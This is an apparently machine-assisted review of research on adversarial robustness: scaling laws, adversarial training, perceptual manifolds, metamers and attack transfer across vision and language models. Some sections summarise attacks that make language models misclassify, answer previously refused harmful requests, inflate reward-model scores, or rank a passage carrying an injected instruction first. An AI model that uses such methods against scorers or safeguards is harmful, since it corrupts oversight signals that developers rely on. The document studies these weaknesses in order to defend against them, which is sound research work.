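### Vision models with standard training

Vision models with standard training have almost no robustness at the budgets researchers usually test. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), every model without adversarial training had a robust accuracy of about 0% at a budget of 0.01. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that budget is about 2.5/255, less than a third of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. At a budget of 0.001, a standard vision transformer still classified 39.8% of images correctly under AutoAttack, the sequence of four attacks that RobustBench uses.

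Early studies found that vision transformers were harder to fool than convolutional networks. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) recounts that later work attributed the difference to training, because convolutional networks became just as robust when trained with the transformers' recipe. Standard attacks still easily reduced the accuracy of both designs to nearly zero.

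A score of zero doesn't rule out small gains from size. Suppose the smallest change that fools a model grows from 0.001 to 0.004 as the model gets larger. The larger model is four times harder to fool by that measure, but both models score 0% when changes of up to 0.01 are allowed. The zero scores do show that any gains were too small to protect the models from changes that people hardly notice.

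Robustness gains are larger when changes to the input are not tailored to the model. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 recent vision models that had been trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, most of them with standard training methods. They altered ImageNet pictures with random changes and coloured geometric masks, and also used existing collections of corrupted pictures and artistic renditions. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong after an attack.

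On average, the attack success rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in model size and 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. The fitted line for data is

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10}(\text{number of images})$$

Over the whole range of data, this is a fall from about 36% to 23%. The effect of size looks much stronger. But Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the two lines separately, and larger models tended to have more data (the correlation was 0.59), so each line includes some of the other variable's effect.

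Size wasn't the only factor. DINOv2-G, which was trained without human labels on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Some models from another family nearly matched it, but they used about 155 times as much data. People still did better. Six participants stayed above 93% accuracy even under the heaviest version of one of the most damaging masks, although they had only ten classes to choose from.

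These results can't be compared with robust accuracy at a fixed budget, because Zimmerli and colleagues set no limit on the size of a change and did not search for the change that would harm each model most. Larger models do better on unusual pictures, but that doesn't make them safe from someone who looks for their particular weaknesses.

### Vision models with adversarial training

With adversarial training, growth does raise robust accuracy at ordinary budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues worked out the first scaling laws for this kind of training, which are formulas that predict performance from the size of the model and the amount of data. They trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, using the standard budget of 8/255. The images came from generators of different quality. For perfect artificial images, one of their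 formulas is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $L$ is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training images. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a network 100 times larger would cut the first term to a tenth but leave the second unchanged, so a larger network helps less and less unless the data grow too. With good artificial images, increasing $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate was most efficient. With worse images, $B$ and $E$ are higher. $E$ would remain even with an infinite network and infinite data.

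Bartoldson and colleagues used the formulas to train a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.6% robust accuracy. That was about one percentage point more than the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and took as much compute to train. The older network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Their best network was larger still, was trained on 500 million samples, and reached 73.7%.

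Further progress would take far more compute. Attacking every training image in ten steps makes each round of training use about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. According to the fitted formulas, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, roughly what people achieve on these attacked images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, hundreds of millions of times the compute used for the best network. This would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of 2024.

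An extrapolation that long could easily be off by a large factor. It also assumes that training methods stay the same, although Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient algorithms and better architectures. Still, the estimate shows that scaling up 2024 methods would not have been a practical way to solve even this small problem.

The leaderboard has moved little since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with the best ordinary classifiers. The newest model on the list dates from 2024. These are the most robust entries for three collections, where CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes:

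| Collection | Budget | Robust accuracy | Same model, clean images | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All robust accuracies are upper bounds, and the one for CIFAR-10 may be slightly too high. Someone may also have trained a better model than the best one listed. The perturbation budget for ImageNet is half the one for CIFAR, so the higher score on ImageNet doesn't mean that it is easier to defend than CIFAR-100.

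Making a model robust also lowers its ordinary accuracy. Part of the gap in the last two columns exists because the best ordinary models use stronger architectures. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture, the average gap was about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen from the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 to about 75%. Not all of that gain is due to size, because the later models also had better training methods and far more training images, many of them artificial. The attacks changed as well.

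### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

Some of the remaining errors aren't really failures of the network, because the attack has made a small, blurry picture unrecognizable or turned it into a fairly clear picture of another class.

To see how often this happens, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images (out of 10,000) that their best network got wrong. Three people and GPT-4 labelled them and rated their confidence. The people gave the original label for about 64% of these images on average, and did considerably better on the same images before the attack. Assuming people would recognize all the images the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, which is the source of the estimate that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their label.

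Under a stricter definition, Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This lowered the number of invalid images to 727, about 7% of the test set and more than a quarter of the network's errors. For 39% of these images, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class.

Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.5% to 96.5%. So the benchmark somewhat understates networks' robustness, but a gap of 17 points remains. The study was small, and its three human raters were members of the research team. The comparison is also unequal, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network and nobody ran a similar search against the people.

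The predicted plateau near 90% is close to the estimate for human raters, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as a sign that invalid images cause the plateau. That is plausible, but the prediction is a long extrapolation and the human estimate comes from three raters, so the match could partly be luck. Invalid images don't explain why networks with standard training score near zero, because those networks fail at much smaller perturbation budgets, where the picture has hardly changed.

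### Language models without adversarial training

Words can't be shifted by small amounts such as 8/255, as pixel values can, so research on language models measures robustness differently. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models into classifiers and let an attacker add a short string, found by search, that did not change the correct answer. They measured the attack success rate only on inputs the model had classified correctly before the attack, so its ordinary mistakes don't make it look less robust.

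They used two families of models: Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the more modern Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia is useful for this purpose because its models share a design and training data and differ mainly in size. The results depended on the task:

- On IMDB, where the model decides whether a film review is positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest.
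- On Spam, where it decides whether an email is spam, the attack success rate was higher for a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than for one with 124 million.
- On WordLength, where it decides which of two words is longer, size made no visible difference.

Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed. Larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and at recognizing harmless answers, but not on Spam. These differences have little to do with how accurate the models are without an attack. On Spam, for instance, even the smallest Pythia model was at least 98% accurate in that setting.

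Howe and colleagues also measured how often attacks got chat versions of Qwen2.5 to answer harmful requests they had refused before. Larger models were consistently more robust. But these models had gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from it, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

Reward models provide another test. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers often train the language model to get high scores, which makes errors in the scores important even without a human attacker. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared three models from one family, all trained on 26 million human or automated preferences and, as far as they know, without adversarial training. In most of the attacks, a search edited a bad answer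 until it outscored a good one. In the last, the attacker added an unrelated sentence to a good answer and succeeded if the score went up. The table shows how often each attack worked:

| Attack | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to characters and words | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Swaps guided by the model's own gradients | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Swaps suggested by another language model | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
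| Unrelated sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The model with 3 billion parameters was the most robust against edits, and the one with 8 billion was about as easy to fool as the smallest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the middle one may be an exception for reasons unrelated to size. But they do show that a larger and more accurate scorer isn't necessarily more robust.

Other studies that Howe and colleagues review also have mixed results. Ganguli and colleagues found a weak tendency for larger models to resist human attackers better, but they compared only three model sizes. Some attacks work better on larger models because those models learn more from the text in their prompts. This ability also makes the models useful, so there is little reason to expect every weakness to shrink as models grow.

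### Language models with adversarial training

Adversarial training has a clearer effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

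Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each attacked example. But each round takes more computation with a larger model, and smaller models reached the same level with less computation overall. Models that started out more robust kept their lead but did not extend it.

A defence is more useful if it also works against attacks the model wasn't trained on. Howe and colleagues trained models against attack strings at the end of the text, then tested them with the string in other positions. After a small move, to 90% of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. After a larger move, to the beginning, no model of any size was reliably robust.

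Other studies found similar limits. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters against simple edits to characters and words. At the strongest setting, the success rate of these edits fell from 93% to 30%, but that of swaps suggested by another language model fell only from 99% to 95%. In vision, Zimmerli and colleagues found that networks trained on pictures with coloured masks were robust to masks of new shapes but not of new colours. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the model has learned to handle one kind of attack.

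### More computation for the attacker

Robustness also depends on how hard the attacker tries. Tamber and colleagues tested a model that ranks passages by their relevance to a search query and had been strongly trained to resist simple edits. A moderate search got an irrelevant passage ranked first in 9% of cases, while a larger search, which could try up to 16 times as many candidates, succeeded in 78%. Against a model without adversarial training, the rate rose from 72% to almost 100%. Testing with only the moderate search would therefore have made the defence look very effective.

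Howe and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose smoothly with the attacker's computation across model sizes and attacks, with or without adversarial training. Larger Pythia models took more search steps to fool than smaller ones, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Each step takes more computation with a larger model because the attacker has to run it, so larger models in both families took more total computation to attack, though they also cost their owners more to run.

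To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much an attacker must spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spends more on adversarial training. If the attacker's cost is roughly proportional to the defender's cost raised to the power $s$, then

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

An exponent of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double its spending whenever the defender does. For every model size studied, $s$ was below 1, which favours the attacker. With $s = 0.5$, for instance, a defender who doubles the training budget forces the attacker to spend only about 41% more.

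The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, because attacking a larger model took more compute for the same amount of compute spent on defence. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a projection, and their main example is a spam classifier. The exponent was also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. However, the defender does adversarial training only once, while an attack of this kind needs a new search for every input.

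Defenders can also use more computation without changing the model's size, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Howe and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) which suggests that this can reliably improve robustness. But in an example from Tamber and colleagues, GPT-5.1 with a high reasoning setting still gave the top relevance score to a passage that began with a violent and irrelevant instruction. One example doesn't show how often this happens, or whether less reasoning would have made it more likely.

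### Is "modest improvement" a fair description?

How much robustness improves with size depends on the kind of model, its training and the test. For vision models with standard training, robust accuracy stays close to zero at the usual attack budgets, but the gains are more than modest on unusual images that weren't designed to fool a particular model. For language models without adversarial training, the gains are inconsistent. With adversarial training, the improvement is large in both fields, but it takes a lot of compute and often doesn't carry over to new attacks.

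This partly supports both sides of the 2018 disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Larger networks, more data and adversarial training have all helped, as Christiano expected. But the estimate of $10^{30}$ operations supports Yudkowsky's view that no realistic amount of computing power would be enough, at least with 2024 training methods. Better methods could still change that, and some of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 are on images that people can't label either.

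The argument from convergence holds only if models become more robust with scale under standard training alone. Vision models have not done so at the budgets researchers have tested, and language models have done so on some tasks but not on others.

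## Can models agree on ordinary inputs and still be fragile?

Even two linear classifiers can agree on all real data and still differ tenfold in how easy they are to fool. Several groups have tested whether neural networks behave like this by studying how they respond to inputs that look nothing like a photograph.

### A linear example

Suppose that real inputs lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the full input space. For example, each input might consist of two numbers, the second of which is always 0 in practice. A direction perpendicular to this subspace is called an off-data direction. Real inputs don't vary along it, so ordinary tests don't show how a model responds to changes in that direction.

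A linear model gives each input $x$ the score

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + v \cdot x$$

where the weight vector $w$ lies in the subspace and $v$ is perpendicular to it. A positive score means "horse" and a negative one "deer". For every real input, $v \cdot x$ is zero, so two models with the same $w$ give it the same score even if their $v$ differ. If we treat the score as the representation, the models have identical kernels, neighbour lists and distances. Every similarity measure gives a perfect result, and null calibration leaves it at 1. The same holds for representations with many entries if matrices take the place of $w$ and $v$.

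An attacker doesn't have to stay in the subspace. Adding a change $\delta$ to the input shifts the score by $(w + v) \cdot \delta$, and a change of a given length has the most effect when it runs parallel to $w + v$. The distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, where the score is zero, is therefore

$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w + v\|} = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\sqrt{\|w\|^2 + \|v\|^2}}$$

The numerator is the margin, the size of the score before the attack. With a margin of 1 and $\|w\| = 1$, the attacker has to move the input by 1 if $v = 0$, but only by $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, if $\|v\| = 10$. Nearly all of that smaller move is along $v$, so it brings the attacked horse hardly any closer to the real deer.

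Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, developed this idea and showed that it holds even if the data vary slightly along $v$. In one of their examples, the data's variance in one direction is a millionth of its variance in another. Tilting the decision boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input.

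Tanay and Griffin also disputed the explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many tiny changes add up because images have so many pixels. They argued that the classifier's score for the unaltered image also grows with image size, so the relative effect of the attack stays the same. When they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, a linear classifier was no easier to fool. They also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half, so the only way to change its answer was to switch the right half between black and white, which also changes the correct answer.

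### Why training might leave off-data weights

The linear example doesn't explain why $\|v\|$ would be large. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found one reason in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Training starts from random weights, and each step adds multiples of the training inputs to each first-layer neuron's weights. If no training input has a component in some direction, the weights keep their random starting values in that direction, and the network responds to input changes along it in a way that it never learned.

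Suppose the input has $d$ values, $\ell$ of the directions are off-data, and $k$ of the network's $m$ neurons are active for a given input. With high probability, the steepest off-data slope of the output is then at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

If half the neurons are active and 90% of the directions are off-data, the output changes by almost 0.5 for each unit moved. An input with 3,072 values of about size 1 has a length of about 55, so moving it a few units is a relatively small change. Melamed and colleagues also proved that, when there are many more off-data directions than neurons, a small change in one fixed direction can flip the label of any input in the subspace.

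The proof suggests two remedies, starting from smaller weights and penalizing large ones. The penalty shrinks the leftover weights a little at every step. In an experiment on handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights in the first layer made the network harder to fool but had almost no effect on attacks that stayed within the data subspace.

These results apply to two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained, and to data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Photographs lie only near such a subspace. For CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance, and 216 account for 95%. Melamed and colleagues leave curved data as an open problem. Leftover starting weights also can't fully explain adversarial examples, because penalties on large weights are routine in image classification and standard networks still have robust accuracies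 near zero. Some fragility also occurs within the region of natural images, where Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples.

### Perceptual manifolds

In a deep network, nobody can simply read off $v$. Researchers can instead ask which inputs the network assigns to a class, including inputs that look like nothing in particular. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all images that it confidently assigns to that class:

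$$\{\, x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9 \,\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of colour values in an image, each scaled between 0 and 1, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. To sample from this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise and change it in small steps that raise the probability of, say, "cat". After each step they reset any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, and they stop once the probability passes 0.9.

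They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$-th principal direction, the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others have a participation ratio of 10. If nearly all the variance lies in one direction, the ratio is close to 1. The sets of images that networks label confidently turned out to be far larger, by this measure, than the sets of real photographs with the same label:

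| Network | Colour values per image | Perceptual manifold | Real images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second estimate, based on how far each sample is from its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 dimensions for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for real images. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential misalignment. The network would confidently classify vastly more images as cats than people would.

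CLIP is especially relevant because its training directly rewards the agreement between vision and language that convergence studies look for. Its image network and text network learned together to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. A real photograph of a cat typically has a similarity of about 0.3 to the text "an image of a cat", and white noise has about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues set a threshold of 0.6, twice the photograph's score, and found images above it that look like noise. The search worked just as well when the text was a meaningless string of letters, and the resulting set of images had about the same dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

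### How size could make a network fragile

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set this large must pass close to every image. They make the argument precise for a simplified case in which the perceptual manifold is a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions. If its centre and the starting image are both random points in the $D$-dimensional unit cube, the average squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is about

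$$\frac{D - d}{6} + \max\left(0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The number 6 appears because the squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. In the $D - d$ directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, the whole difference remains. In the other $d$ directions, the ellipsoid covers part of it.

For $D = 3{,}072$ and $d = 10$, the squared distance is about 510, almost as large as between two random images. For $d = 3{,}060$ and $R = 20$, it is only about 9, but with the same $d$ and $R = 1$, it is about 468. A high-dimensional ellipsoid is therefore close only if it is also wide. In their simulation, Salvatore and colleagues chose radii that match the estimated volume of a standard network's manifold, and the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. An attacker who can change every colour value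 by up to 8/255 can cover a squared distance of at most 3, so the simplified model makes fragility plausible but doesn't fully explain it.

A further test of the idea used 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds. Random images were also farther from these manifolds, with a squared distance of about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Starting from real photographs gave slightly shorter distances but a similar pattern. ImageNet networks showed the same two trends.

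Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for real images, and their samples still mostly looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the manifolds for "horse", "dog" and "deer" had participation ratios of 80 to 140, and some of their samples were recognizable animals. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, every manifold had a participation ratio of at least about 1,400, and none of the samples shown in the paper was recognizable.

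### From correlation to cause

There are several reasons to be careful about concluding that a lower-dimensional manifold makes a network robust. One is how the dimension is measured. The search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident, so if it has to change the noise only slightly, the samples will still be almost pure noise. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, and Salvatore and colleagues measured about 3,060 from a million samples for the standard network. That result therefore mostly reflects how short the search was. It is still evidence of fragility, but the dimension and the distance are then largely the same finding, so a correlation between them is to be expected.

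The confidence threshold may also account for some of the difference in dimension. Robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60 to 70% on CIFAR-10 test images, while standard ones often give it 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore much harder to reach in a robust network, and the search has to go further from the noise. An attack succeeds whenever a wrong class has a higher probability than the right one, even if that probability is below 0.9.

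Adversarial training could also be a common cause, improving robust accuracy by one route and lowering the manifolds' dimension by another. The robust networks came from the RobustBench leaderboard, where adversarial training is the dominant method. Testing this would require lowering the dimension without training on attacked images, then measuring robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues didn't do this. They describe lower dimension as a likely prerequisite for robustness, but don't claim that it is enough.

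The sign of the relationship also depends on the measure. Two of the same researchers had earlier contributed to *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), which found nearly the opposite. The study searched random flat slices through image space for images of a chosen class and recorded the fewest dimensions a slice needed for the search to succeed. If a slice with few dimensions is enough, the set of images in that class must be large. By this measure, too, the classes of a standard CIFAR-10 network had over 3,000 dimensions. But larger training sets and wider networks went with higher dimensions, and so did better accuracy on noisy and corrupted photographs. Of the techniques tested, only averaging the outputs of several networks improved accuracy while lowering the dimension.

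The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Fort and colleagues tested random noise and common corruptions, not attacks within a fixed budget. A network with a larger set of "cat" images may be correctly including more damaged photographs of cats, wrongly including more images that aren't cats, or both. The dimension alone doesn't show which. People's concept of a cat would also have a very high dimension by the definition used for networks, since a cat with a little noise added in any direction still looks like a cat. Salvatore and colleagues used a much narrower standard, comparing networks with collections of real photographs.

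### Model metamers

Perceptual manifolds concern a network's final answer. A related method looks at the representations themselves and allows a direct comparison between models. In research on human perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for neural networks:

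1. Choose a natural image and record the activations it produces in one layer.
2. Start from white noise and adjust its pixels step by step until it produces nearly the same activations in that layer.
3. Keep the result only if the match is much closer than between random pairs of images and the network gives both images the same label.

The later layers depend only on the chosen layer's output, so they match too. If the network is insensitive to the same differences as people are, people should place the metamer in the same category as the original image.

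Participants mostly failed to recognize the metamers. They sorted images into 16 categories, so guessing would give about 6% accuracy. They could often recognize metamers made from early layers, but their accuracy fell with depth and came close to chance in the last layers of all ten standard vision models. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise. The five models trained on larger datasets did no better than the others. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks for recognizing spoken words.

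Metamers and adversarial examples reveal opposite errors. An adversarial example looks unchanged to people but changes the network's answer, whereas a metamer looks completely different to people but barely changes the network's representation. A network can make one error without the other. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognize, though still harder than natural images, and that training with random changes of the same size didn't help. Across 26 vision models, adversarial robustness and metamer recognizability had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because models with adversarial training differed from those without it. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two other networks were about equally robust, but one had much more recognizable metamers.

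Feather and colleagues also showed each model's metamers to the other models. Other models generally failed to recognize metamers from the late layers of a standard network, even though all the models classify natural images well. Metamers that other models could recognize also tended to be recognizable to people. Much of what a standard network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network. The search for metamers doesn't sample them evenly, so it can't show what share of them is unrecognizable. But changing the search procedure didn't make people much better at recognizing the metamers.

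### Same images, different invariances

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest real counterpart to the linear example. Nanda and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture on the same CIFAR-10 images, changing only the random starting weights. On ordinary images, the networks' representations had a CKA of 0.967. The researchers then made metamers for one network and used CKA to compare the other network's representations of the originals and the metamers. A score of 1 would mean that the second network is unaffected by the same changes as the first.

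| | Two standard networks | Two adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA on ordinary images | 0.967 | 0.937 |
| Shared invariance | 0.56 to 0.61 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Same label for the metamers | 35% to 52% | 89% to 90% |
| Shared invariance, worst case | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0.08 to 0.10 |

The standard pair was slightly more similar on ordinary images than the adversarially trained pair but shared far fewer invariances. Chance similarity makes the absolute CKA scores hard to interpret, but it can't explain why only one pair shows a large gap. The last row reports a search for images that one network represents like the original and the other represents as differently as possible. Such images were easy to find for both pairs, so even adversarial training doesn't prevent two networks from representing deliberately chosen inputs differently.

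Ordinary similarity scores miss such differences because they are computed on a fixed set of inputs. They are also symmetric, but shared invariance may not be, as Nanda and colleagues point out. A network that gives every image the same output has all the invariances of any other network, but the other network may not have all of the constant network's invariances.

Newer work shows that models share some invariances. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) optimizes a single metamer for several models at once, which makes it more recognizable because it no longer reflects the peculiarities of one model. But metamers from groups of standard transformers were neither natural-looking nor recognizable, and those from groups of robust transformers looked natural but were still hard to recognize.

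In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) measured how much different designs share. They fitted each of 80 image classifiers, from 15 architecture families, to predict activity in two areas of the human visual cortex. They then made 9,000 metamers, each of which had to preserve the predictions of every model in one family. An error of 0 means that a model predicts the same brain activity for the metamer as for the original, and an error of 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs. The average error was 0.09 within the family that a metamer was made for and 0.41 in other families.

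Some advantage within the family is inevitable, because the search optimized for those models. An error of 0.41 is also well below 1, so the families ignore much of the same information. But both brain areas belong to the early and middle stages of visual processing, and Feather and colleagues found the largest disagreements in late layers.

### Would broader data extend the agreement?

A proponent of convergence can reply that whether a direction is off-data depends on the dataset. Models trained on a much wider range of inputs would have fewer off-data directions, and they would have to agree on inputs that now seem strange. In the linear example, training on real inputs that vary along $v$ would tend to reduce $v$.

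There is some evidence that models can agree on ordinary inputs and still be fragile. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* compares how language models and text-embedding models represent common English words, and finds higher neighbour overlap for more frequent words. The shortfall in agreement is roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, just as the error of an average shrinks with sample size. Models trained on more data also agreed more. But at that rate, a hundred times as many examples would only reduce the shortfall to a tenth, and the paper predicts little agreement on inputs far outside the training data.

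*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, including on unfamiliar inputs. On materials like those in the training data, models that predicted energies well had similar representations, while weaker models differed from them and from each other. Most of these models had not trained on molecules like those in a second collection. On that collection, the models agreed less about which molecules were close neighbours, but scored higher on measures of overall similarity.

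The overall similarity was higher because nearly all the models had fallen back on representations that contained little information about the molecules, not because they represented the molecules better. One model that Edamadaka and colleagues examined also predicted the molecules' energies less accurately. Models can thus become more alike on unusual inputs because their representations omit the same information. A study of convergence on such inputs would have to check that the representations still contain the relevant information.

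For images, more data has not had the effect the reply predicts. Larger datasets improve accuracy on drawings, silhouettes and other unusual pictures, but Feather and colleagues found no relation between this kind of accuracy and how recognizable a model's metamers are. Broader data would also have to vary enough along $v$. If $\|v\| = 10$ and new inputs vary along $v$ by only 0.01, the score changes by 0.1. With a margin of 1, the model would still classify all of them correctly, so training on them would do little to change $v$.

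Collecting more kinds of natural images is therefore an inefficient way to cover the inputs that an attacker would find. Searching for those inputs during training is much faster, but that is adversarial training, which the argument from convergence does not rely on.

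## Do models share their weaknesses as well as their concepts?

An attack transfers when a change designed to fool one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues noticed this in their first experiments with adversarial examples, even between networks with different designs and different training images.

The transfer of adversarial examples between models matters for the argument from convergence because it shows whether models' weaknesses are individual or shared. If every network made its own arbitrary errors, networks that became more alike on all inputs would have to lose most of them. But convergence won't remove errors that networks already share, and it may spread them to models that didn't have them.

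Model metamers suggested that networks make different errors, since many of the changes that a standard network doesn't respond to seem specific to that network. Adversarial attacks exploit the opposite fault, a strong response to changes that people ignore, and networks have a fair number of these sensitivities in common.

### How often attacks transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy (79% to 83%). For each pair, they attacked both models with a budget of 8/255 and counted how often the altered images fooled the other one, using only images that both had classified correctly. Their score is the logarithm of this percentage. They also trained many copies of two designs, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a small vision transformer (ViT-S), and compared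 copies with different training. Each row of the table also includes the differences in the rows above it, so networks with different training methods also had different settings and starting weights. Converted back to percentages, the average scores are:

| Difference between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 57% | 68% |
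| Training method, such as the type of supervision | 26% | 31% |

The figure is about 15% for pairs drawn from the 69 different designs, which also differed in some of these ways. These percentages come from averaging logarithms, so the ordinary averages may be somewhat higher.

The 69% transfer rate in the first row suggests that most of the weakness comes from the data, the design or the training method, which these networks had in common. Attacks would rarely transfer between networks with different random starting weights if they mainly exploited what remains of those weights after training, a explanation of fragility that Melamed and colleagues studied.

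Transfer between architectures depended most on the overall design, such as convolutional network or transformer, and also on how the network first reads in the image. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise reports that standard networks share weaknesses when their designs are closely related, as with two versions of DenseNet. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found almost no shared sensitivity among standard classifiers, but some among adversarially trained ones. Standard networks of different designs thus share some weaknesses, but far fewer than near-copies do.

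### Patterns that predict labels but are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks share errors because they learn the same real patterns. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for "horse" and $-1$ for "deer". A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, so that for some $\rho > 0$

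$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst change an attacker can make, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

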